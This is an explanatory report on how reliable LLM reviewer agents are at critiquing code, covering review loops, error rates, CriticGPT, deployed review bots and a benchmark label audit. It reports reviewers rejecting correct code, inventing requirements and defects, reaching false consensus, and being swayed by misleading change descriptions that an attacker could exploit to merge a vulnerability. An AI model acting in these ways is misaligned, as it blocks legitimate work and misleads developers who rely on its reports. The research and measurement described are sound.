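# How reliable is natural-language critique between coding agents?

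## How coding agents review one another's work

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes a task. In a multi-agent coding system, several of these agents work on the same code, each with its own role. The roles usually follow those of a human software team. A writer agent writes or edits the code, and a reviewer agent inspects it and returns a verdict, comments or a rewritten version. Some systems add a third agent, called a critic, to check the review.

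Coding agents usually write their reviews in ordinary English. Each defect a review reports is called a finding, a claim about the code that may be true or false. OpenAI said in December 2025 that its agent, Codex, reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that agents review nearly every pull request at Anthropic. Whether companies should rely on these reviews depends on how often the findings are true and what happens when they aren't.

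### From task to merge

Suppose an engineer asks for login sessions to end on time. The writer agent reads the repository, adds a function called `parseExpiry` that converts stored text into an expiry time, and opens a pull request. The reviewer agent receives the diff (the lines added and removed), some surrounding code, and any description the writer attached. It replies that `parseExpiry` silently returns 0 on malformed input, a sample finding from *Code Review*, Anthropic's manual for its review product. The writer agent treats the comment as a request, edits the function, and submits a new version for the reviewer to read. When the reviewer has no more complaints or the system reaches its limit on review rounds, the change goes through automated tests and merges into the main code. Many teams also run the tests earlier.

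Loops like this already run with little human attention. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with an empty repository in August 2025 and five months later had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, with no hand-typed code. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for further reviews, answers their comments and repeats until every agent reviewer is satisfied. People may look at a pull request but don't have to. The team also uses tests and custom linters (programs that check code against fixed rules), so the code doesn't depend only on the reviewers' opinions. Many research systems have a weaker stopping rule than reviewer satisfaction. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds language models in agent systems, found that the most common way to stop was after a fixed number of stages or rounds,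 with no objective test of quality.

The loop of drafting, critique and revision dates from 2023. That March, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model draft an answer, write feedback on it and revise, up to four times. With GPT-4, the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its score on maths problems barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models rarely noticed their own errors in maths; ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. In July, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) split the roles between a programmer and a reviewer in a simulated software company, who talked until two successive edits left the code unchanged or they had exchanged ten rounds. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced the chat with structured documents. Its early versions still missed errors in review because of hallucination,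 and a step that runs the code was added. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) reported that gains were often modest after counting the computation used for repair, and that 1.58 times as many repairs succeeded when an experienced programmer wrote the feedback instead of GPT-4. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models reviewing their own answers with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

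Those models are long out of date, and a model rereading its own maths differs from a second model reading someone else's code. Huang and colleagues count other models as a source of external feedback. But a second model that only reads the code adds another reading of it, not facts about what it does when it runs. Researchers have since argued mostly about whether another reading is enough.

### Comment, block, rewrite

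If the finding about `parseExpiry` is false because the reviewer agent misread the function, which already raises an error on malformed input, the consequences depend on what the reviewer is allowed to do.

An advisory reviewer can comment on code but can't block it. Anthropic's product works this way by default. It posts findings beside the relevant lines, and its status check always ends as neutral, so it never stops a merge. If the reader can tell that a comment is false, it wastes a few minutes and makes them slightly less attentive to the next one. But a writer agent instructed to address all feedback may simply edit the function, in which case the comment isn't advisory in practice.

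Under gating review, the reviewer can block or approve a change. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a repository setting determines whether review is gating. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a "request changes" review is only informational until a rule requires reviews. With the rule on, an objection from someone with write access blocks the merge until that same reviewer approves. A mistaken objection can therefore delay correct code, and the quickest way to get the code merged may be to change it until the reviewer is satisfied. Gating can also make a missed bug more harmful, because the bug gets merged if the team treats an approval as permission to merge.

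*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that qualitative review should inform work but not block it. It reserves the word "verifier" for checks that return pass or fail and are suitable for blocking, such as tests, type-checkers, linters and yes/no rubrics. The distinction is less clear in practice. In NS2, the same team's open-source system, reviewer agents help decide whether work moves forward or goes back for revision. Anthropic's neutral check includes a machine-readable count of findings by severity, and the manual explains how a team's own scripts can read that count and block the merge, which takes only a few lines of configuration.

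The third power is to rewrite the code, as in the experiments where Claude and Codex revise each other's programs. The false claim about `parseExpiry` would then lead to a mistaken repair, which at best adds a redundant check and at worst suppresses an error that another part of the program relied on. The reviewer may leave only the new code, with no written claim for anyone to dispute. The same Anthropic product also has a `--fix` option that applies the findings to the files after the review.

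Lopopolo argues for few gates on code changes because, when agents produce changes far faster than people can inspect them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the same post, Lopopolo concedes that this policy would be irresponsible for a team with low throughput. The argument holds only if a person or a test notices what needs correcting.

### What the feedback consists of

Fu and colleagues found critique followed by repair in nearly every multi-agent coding system they surveyed. The systems differ in how many repairs they allow and how much information the feedback contains, but most of all in whether the feedback comes from a model reading the code or from running a program.

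Free prose is the loosest form of critique, and structured fields constrain it. The template in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* requires each finding to have a title of at most 80 characters, an explanation, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 to 3, and a file path with a line range. The review must end with a verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". These fields make findings easier to sort and check, since a reader knows where to look, but they don't make the findings more accurate. A reviewer can cite the right line and still misdescribe it, and the model generates the confidence score itself.

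Reviews can also draw on output from tools. A compiler reports that code does not build, a static analyser flags suspicious patterns without running the code, and a test passes or fails. A fuzzer feeds a program generated inputs until one crashes it, then reports that input. Evidence is grounded when it comes from a check that somebody actually ran, such as a test or a sound static analysis. Fu and colleagues want agents' critiques to interpret such evidence, not replace it.

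The survey by Fu and colleagues also contains the best argument for reviewing code without running it. In one system, QualityFlow, a model reasoned through programs step by step and predicted test results with precision and recall above 98%. Those programs were short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, much simpler than a change that touches a dozen files. The researchers conclude that reading may catch many ordinary bugs, but that crashes, exhausted memory and boundary cases require running the code. Tests can also miss bugs, because an agent may write them with the same misunderstanding that caused the bug.

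Qian and colleagues give a rough early measure of what each kind of feedback added. When they stopped ChatDev before its prose review, 74% of the programs ran. That rose to 81% after the review and 88% after a testing stage with real error messages. But the share of programs without placeholder code fell from 62.5% to 57.5% over the review stage. The overall quality score, which multiplies several measures, rose only from 0.369 to 0.372 after the review, then to 0.395 after testing.

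### Counting the errors

Studies of code review report several rates that are easy to confuse. A reviewer agent might be given 100 programs, of which 70 work and 30 have a defect, and accept or reject each one.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct programs | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Defective programs | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A false rejection, or over-rejection, is a verdict that correct code is wrong. The reviewer rejects 14 of the 70 correct programs, a false rejection rate of 20%. A false acceptance is a verdict that defective code is right. The reviewer accepts 9 of the 30 defective programs, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right, 21 of 35, or 60%. Recall is the share of defective programs that it rejects, 21 of 30, or 70%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 +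 0.7), or about 65%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 77%.

Precision depends heavily on how much of the code is defective. If the same reviewer, with the same error rates, checks 90 correct programs and 10 defective ones, it rejects 18 of the correct programs and 7 of the defective ones, and its precision falls to 28%. Precision measured on a benchmark full of planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a team should expect on code that mostly works.

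Many studies count findings instead of programs, and the two counts can disagree, because a reviewer may correctly reject a defective program but cite a defect that doesn't exist. Recall is also much harder to establish than precision, because it requires knowing about the defects that the reviewer missed. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAgent*, ran a team of reviewing agents over 3,545 code changes and confirmed by hand 449 of the 483 vulnerabilities it flagged, a precision of 93%. Without the supervising agent that kept the conversation on topic, they confirmed 413 of 564, or 73%. They built their list of true vulnerabilities by checking what CodeAgent had flagged, so the numbers don't measure how many it missed.

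The remaining rate is the regression rate, the share of programs that worked before the review and fail after it. Suppose the writer agent revises all 35 rejected programs, repairs 12 of the 21 defective ones and breaks 5 of the 14 that were fine. The number of working programs rises from 70 to 77, but 5 of the original 70 no longer work, a regression rate of about 7%. A study that reports only the totals before and after the review would not show these regressions.

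### Three threats

A hallucinated finding reports a defect that the code does not have. Early results on self-correction suggest how such findings do harm. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking for a review can itself lead a model to abandon a good first answer. When they used the answer key to stop the review loop as soon as an answer was correct, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds. Much of the gap comes from revising answers that were already correct.

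Misleading text is a different problem because it can sway a reviewer that might have judged the code correctly without it. A reviewer agent reads titles, descriptions and comments along with the code, and whoever wrote the change usually wrote those too. A framing effect occurs when a different description of the same code changes the reviewer's verdict. If a note that all tests pass led the reviewer in the table to accept 6 of the 21 defective programs it had rejected, its recall would drop from 70% to 50%. The cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to read code in a way that fits a claim already made about it. An over-confident writer agent can trigger this bias by accident, and an attacker can exploit it to get a vulnerability merged.

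Bias can also build up over several turns. In a second round, the reviewer agent often sees its own first review and the writer's replies, and these earlier claims can bias it as a misleading description can in a single round. Agents may also reach a false consensus, agreeing because the procedure rewards agreement rather than because the evidence supports it. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of a GPT-3.5 model read one another's answers to GSM8K problems and revised their own. After two rounds and nine responses in all, the debate scored 83.0%, while a simple majority vote over nine responses, with no discussion, scored 88.2%.

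## OpenAI's code critics and the review bots now in use

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI researchers trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. They built it to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings are used in training, so training can reward a bug that the contractors miss. Despite its name, CriticGPT acted as a reviewer agent, since it read code and not other reviews. It belongs to the GPT-4 family and is long out of date, but the project measured both caught bugs and hallucinated findings, and OpenAI's later reviewer built on its findings.

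### Planting bugs to train a critic

Training a critic on human ratings only works if the raters can tell a good critique from a bad one. They often can't on ordinary code, because they may not know whether it contains a serious bug or whether an obscure complaint is true. OpenAI therefore had contractors edit subtle bugs into answers from ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had just caught it in review. It also asked them to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce that rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

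The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained at least one nitpick or at least one "fake problem", the form's name for a hallucinated bug. They also gave each critique an overall rating. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

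The questions had to be separate because a critique that finds a serious bug and also invents one may be more useful than a critique with two accurate quibbles. Raters agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on the other questions, so the hallucination scores are less reliable than the detection scores.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's 63% of the time. But the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. CriticGPT hallucinated fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still called its absolute rate "quite high".

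In one of OpenAI's published samples, CriticGPT reviews a short encryption program. It warns that an import may clash with an older library, and that the program throws away the tag used to detect tampering. The caption says that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but doesn't identify which, and a reader who doesn't know the library would struggle to tell.

### Catching more, inventing more

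The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to mention the planted bug, partly because more claims cover more of the program. Longer critiques were also more likely to contain something false, and models that hallucinated more often tended to catch more bugs. Reinforcement learning by itself made CriticGPT more cautious. Its claims became more precise, but it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors.

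To control this, the team added a search step that runs when the critic writes its review. Each comment in a critique begins by quoting a piece of the code, so the program can force another comment by inserting the marker that opens a quotation. The search forces a first comment, samples four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a further comment onto each survivor, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has run four rounds. That gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of

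reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one candidate critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4 (invented numbers). With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Changing the modifier doesn't require retraining the critic. The team tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five comments, and used the third as the standard CriticGPT. They didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a full training run for each.

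Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of the search. The contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer hallucinated bugs, though still more than critiques contractors wrote alone. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false findings, a step that is missing when a reviewer agent sends its critique straight to a writer agent.

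These results came from short, single-file programs. The team also tried a harder test, in which contractors had twenty minutes to pick the working solution from a pair of competition-style programs without running either. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them.

### The reviewer that OpenAI deployed

By late 2025 OpenAI had a code reviewer in daily use, trained as part of its Codex models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for precision, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. A reviewer that finds every bug protects nobody once people stop reading it. They want each comment to have a high value of

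P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A review comment is worth posting when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F), where p is the chance that the comment is right, S is the time saved if it is, V is the time needed to check it and F is the extra time wasted if it is a false alarm. If catching a bug would save two hours, checking the comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty, the comment is worth posting once it has a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only fifteen minutes, the threshold rises to 86%. If fixing the problem saves less time than checking the comment takes, the comment isn't worth posting even when it is certainly right. The right precision therefore depends on the code, and OpenAI lets teams adjust the reviewer through instructions kept in the repository. However, *Are LLMs Reliable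 Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate prompts can increase the rejection of correct code.

Choosing a threshold trades missed problems against false alarms. To reduce both, Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer read the whole repository and run code. Most earlier tools had received only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and code execution, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. Repository access helps because a complaint like "nothing validates this input" is a guess until the reviewer has looked for the validator in other files.

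The usage figures are encouraging but indirect evidence of reliability. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with Codex's help. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, though that figure covers only people who chose to react. A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was correct, particularly if an agent made the change.

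OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a more direct test of missed bugs, although it is a customer story on the vendor's own site. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on them. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of the total. All of these changes had already passed review, so the comments were an improvement on the original reviews. But the engineers were judging with hindsight, and because the test included only harmful changes, it didn't measure how often Codex complains about harmless ones.

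### What developers reply

Review bots have spread well beyond OpenAI. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells a review bot, sponsored the survey. In December 2026 GitHub added a Copilot tier that combines findings from eight review agents (Pogorelec, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026).

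The largest study of developers' replies to review bots examined CodeRabbit's bot. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 of the bot's review comments, each with a developer's response, from 239 open-source repositories between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

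That rejection rate covers only the comments that developers replied to, about 9% of the 332,693 CodeRabbit comments the researchers started with. Developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without answering, so the replies may over-represent disagreement. The labels also lean towards rejection. The researchers sorted 297 cases by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest, with instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the suggestion, planned to act on it or tagged another person. A reply that only asked the bot a question could therefore count as a rejection.

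The reasons are more informative than the total:

| Reason for rejection | Comments | Share of rejections |
|---|---:|---:|
| The reported problem wasn't a defect | 7,570 | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker design on purpose | 4,141 | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 3,204 | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the scope of the change | 1,763 | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with or reported the problem | 822 | 4.7% |

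In one case from the first row, the bot warned of an infinite loop in code that loads pages of results. The developer answered that the server decides whether there is a next page, so the loop would end. In a case from the second row, the bot correctly noted that the code lacked error handling and asked for it, but the developer replied that none was intended in a prototype.

Lin and colleagues group the first, fourth and fifth rows as "invalid", and together these account for 58.0% of rejections. This category is too broad for counting hallucinated findings, because an out-of-scope or repeated complaint can be true. The 7,570 comments in the first row are a better count. They make up 24% of all comments that received a reply, which is less than half the reported rejection rate but still a lot of false alarms.

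Over the two years, the rejection rate fell by about half a percentage point a month, and the acceptance rate rose at the same pace. Invalid comments shrank as a share of rejections by about 0.3 points a month, while the share from disagreements over design and preference rose by about as much. The researchers conclude that CodeRabbit was getting technically better but not learning what developers wanted. The evidence for technical improvement is a little thin, since false alarms on their own showed no statistically significant trend.

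CodeRabbit raised false alarms even with access to the repository and to more than 25 linters and security scanners, so context alone doesn't prevent them. The bot had misunderstood the code under review in 43.4% of the false alarms, and how the wider system was designed to behave in another 43.0%. Only 10.3% came from failing to see code in other files, the cause that repository access most obviously addresses. Lin and colleagues also trained small models to filter out comments that developers would probably reject.

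### Wrong, invented or unwanted

Developers' responses to other bots look more favourable. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *"Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk"*, examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories and found that project members had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's threads as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates don't rank the bots by accuracy. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation and layout, while almost 89% of Codex's were about functional defects, which take more work to check and fix. Project members can also close a thread with one click, whether or not the comment was right.

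To find out why threads stayed open, the researchers read 470 unresolved discussions with a reply from the pull request's author. In 67 of them (14%), the developer said the bot was wrong. The researchers attributed 63 of these to factual errors or false positives. In one, the bot flagged the grammar of a message that was already correct. They classed only the other four as hallucinations, where the bot based its criticism on something that didn't exist. In one of those, the bot wrote that a change had removed necessary Java setup steps, and the developer replied that the steps had never been there.

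Outright fabrication was therefore rare, at under 1% of the sample, and misreading real code was much more common. A misreading does the same damage if someone acts on it, and it may be harder to dismiss because the code exists.

The largest group, 114 discussions, were comments that developers had accepted without closing the thread. In another 112, the developer defended the existing behaviour as intentional. The rest included fixes postponed to a later change, questions that needed a colleague's answer, and suggested changes that the developer thought weren't worth making. Counting all 470 as mistakes by the bots would overstate their error rate several times over.

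Even a developer who flatly says a comment is wrong can be mistaken. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described several times when a Codex comment on her own code looked wrong but proved right after an hour of investigation. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also had trouble, because they didn't maintain the code they were judging.

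*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows that maintainers leave many real bugs unfixed. The benchmark had agents search 20 repositories as they stood in January 2025, then compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched. But when a panel of other models tried to demonstrate a sample of the unmatched findings by running the code, it confirmed 84% as real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. The agents searched whole repositories instead of reviewing new changes, so these percentages don't apply to pull requests.

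### Newer models and the same trade-off

Reviewer agents have improved quickly since the CodeRabbit data ended. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each with a bug that people had found before or after the merge. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs in its first five comments, and Claude Opus 5, from July, caught 71.9%. On two large private repositories, detection rates fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the diff.

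Much of that improvement came with longer reviews. Opus 4.6 wrote about 2.3 comments per pull request and Opus 5 about 6.3. When only each model's top comment is counted, the detection rate rose much less, from about 36% to 42%. Yang and colleagues measured only whether a review included the known bug, not how many of the additional comments were false. The reviewers also seldom ran code, though OpenAI had found that ability very valuable. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%.

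Paina and colleagues found a gentler trade-off than McAleese's team had. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, from its lowest to its highest setting, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%. Precision stayed near 7%, so the additional findings matched maintainers' fixes about as often as the first ones did. Even at the same error rate, though, three times as many findings include three times as many false ones for somebody to check. The number of findings also doesn't explain the differences in validity between models. Claude Sonnet 5 reported fewer than half as many findings as Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, yet both were in the group with the most invalid findings, where the panel confirmed only 64–73%.

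## Do reviewers reject correct code? An original study and its replication

Developers' replies give only a rough idea of how often a reviewer agent complains about correct code. A benchmark allows a more controlled test. Researchers show a model a written requirement and a short program, either one they believe is correct or one they believe is buggy, and ask whether the program meets the requirement.

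Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested GPT-4o on the reference solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. It rejected 47.6% of the solutions, and 89.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected program. However, every program in the study was supposed to be correct, so a model that approved everything would have had a perfect score. That makes it hard to judge the two alternative prompts that Jin and Chen proposed. One had the model describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two descriptions. GPT-4o approved 85.4% of the solutions with that prompt, but we can't tell from this experiment how many buggy programs it would also have approved.

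### Three prompts

Jin and Chen's larger study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct program with a buggy version. It used 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with known bugs. Five models reviewed the programs without running them: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, from the Llama and Mistral families. The shortest prompt required only a YES or NO, and a longer one also required an explanation. The full prompt required a verdict and then, if it was NO, an explanation and a fixed version of the code. The prompts included an instruction to ignore indentation errors.

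GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% when it was asked only for a verdict to 58.5% when it was also asked for an explanation, and to 73.2% when it was asked for a fix as well. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the full prompt led it to catch four more buggy programs but reject 77 more correct ones. The effect was smaller for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, while the Mistral model rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs when asked for an explanation, but more when asked for a fix. The baseline is also uncertain, since GPT-4o's verdict-only rate on HumanEval was 47.6% in the earlier study.

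Jin and Chen call this pattern overcorrection. In their account, asking a model to justify its answer and then patch the code biases it toward finding a fault. The model reads the whole prompt before it answers, so a request for a fix can influence the verdict even when the verdict comes before the fix. They sorted 4,190 mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48.2%, the model made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

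The order of the verdict and explanation may matter as much as the length of the answer. In all three prompts the verdict comes first, so the model explains a decision it has already made, and the explanation doesn't always support it. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it had usually rejected the code and then argued that the code was fine. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the order directly by having 12 models review matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For three models that normally gave short answers, moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step after the verdict didn't help. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little.

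### Testing the reviewer's own fix

A rejection under the full prompt comes with a proposed fix, which a program can run. Jin and Chen used this to build what they call a fix-guided filter. It runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests, and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Filter's decision |
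|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Overturn the rejection, since the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Overturn the rejection, since the fix broke the program |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the reviewer again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

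Anyone who has the benchmark's tests could run them on the submitted program and skip the reviewer. The filter is therefore useful in practice only if it works with the information a reviewer would normally have, and the original study didn't test that.

### Checking the answer key

All of these rates depend on the "correct" programs being correct, which researchers had reason to doubt. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution, which checks whether a date is valid, was meant to reject day 31 only in April, June, September and November. Because it lacks a pair of brackets, it rejects day 31 in every month, including valid dates such as 12-31-1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the error. If a reviewer correctly reported this bug, a study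 that relied on the label would count the report as a false rejection.

In November 2026, Farrag (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*) checked the labels in Jin and Chen's experiment, then repeated it with their programs, prompts and filter. The reviewers were six current models from six vendors, mostly small and fast: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Farrag also added Java translations of the HumanEval problems.

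The worst problem was in MBPP. Each released test defines a function called `check` that contains three assertions (statements that raise an error if the program's output is wrong), but nothing calls `check`. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 programs labeled correct and 252 of those labeled buggy. When Farrag called the assertions, 507 of the programs labeled correct passed and none of those labeled buggy did. The wrong labels came with the source data, but running the assertions would have exposed some of them.

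MBPP's 533 pairs came from only 91 distinct problems, so each correct program appeared about six times. Eight of these supposedly correct programs failed stronger tests, and together they appeared in 46 pairs. Of the 528 distinct buggy versions, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation. Restoring the indentation in 28 of these produces an apparently correct program. A model that followed the instruction to ignore indentation and approved one of them would have been marked wrong.

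Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available, including the expanded HumanEval tests built by Liu, Xia and colleagues, and kept the programs whose labels the tests confirmed. This audited set had 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Farrag then searched for inputs that would make the 424 fail, and found that 79 of them were defective too. Many of these were Java translations in which a number could overflow or a remainder involving a negative number differed from Python's.

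The reviewers had often spotted these defects. Under the full prompt, 135 of the "correct" programs had been rejected by at least one reviewer. Farrag confirmed defects in 77 of those, judged 29 ambiguous and found no defect in 23. In 39 of the defective programs, Farrag found the defect only by going through the rejections one by one, and a reviewer had already named it in 29 of these. Some of the requirements were also wrong. One MBPP problem is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but the answer given for 5 is 4, and 4! = 24 is not divisible by 5.

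The corrected false rejection rate is probably slightly too low. Farrag searched for defects mainly among rejected programs, so defective programs that every reviewer accepted are probably still counted as correct. Also, 29 of the 79 programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the language to store. Some teams would want a reviewer to reject code for that, and others would find it pedantic.

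### Newer models or better labels?

Farrag reports the results at each stage of the correction. The "adjudicated" labels are the ones after the search for defects.

| Reviewers and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, full prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original five models, released labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, released labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
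| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

In the replication, the full prompt again raised false rejection, by 5.4 percentage points on the audited labels (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7), and the rate rose for all six models. Before the main run, Farrag had chosen five points as the smallest increase that would justify switching prompts, and the interval includes that threshold. On the adjudicated labels the increase was 2.2 points (1.1 to 3.2), well below the threshold. It was 3.7 points if the programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct. Between the two studies, the base rate changed most, while the proportional increase hardly changed. With the original scoring, the full prompt multiplied false rejections by 1.45 in the first study and 1.37 in the second.

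The 60.7% and 20.3% figures use the same programs, labels and scoring, so bad labels can't explain the gap between them. Newer models are the most likely explanation, though the sampling settings and system prompts also changed. The problems have been public since 2021, so newer models may also have seen the reference solutions in training. Mahmud raises the same risk about the Verilog problems.

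Mahmud's results support the idea that the choice of model matters a great deal, since all 12 models reviewed the same modules with the same prompt within two days. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%, and the older GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected. Newer and larger models weren't always better, but Farrag found a large difference within one model family. Under the full prompt and the audited labels, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Haiku 18.6%.

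Better labels explain most of the fall from 20.3% to 5.9%. The audited figures also include the Java programs, which the models rejected more often, so the table understates the audit's effect on the Python results. On the same Python answers, the audit lowered the false rejection rate under the full prompt from 14.3% to 8.8% on HumanEval and from 28.9% to 18.0% on MBPP. Changing the reviewers made a bigger difference in percentage points than the audit did, but most of the false rejections that remained with the newer models came from errors in the answer key.

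Bad labels can also make reviewers look too lenient. Mahmud found six Verilog pairs in which the "buggy" module had the same logic as the correct one and failed its tests only because of simulator quirks. Those six pairs, out of 120, accounted for 59 of the 118 times a model appeared to miss a bug.

### Running the code

The fix-guided filter also looks more effective with better labels. In Farrag's rerun, it overturned 62 of 195 false rejections on the audited Python programs, which lowered the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, a much smaller cut than Jin and Chen had reported. But many of the rejections it kept were right. In 82 cases the original program and the fix gave different outputs on some input, and in 64 of those the input was valid under the requirement. The requirement supported the fix's output 57 times and the original program's twice. When Farrag left out programs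 known to be defective, the filter overturned 30 of 58 false rejections.

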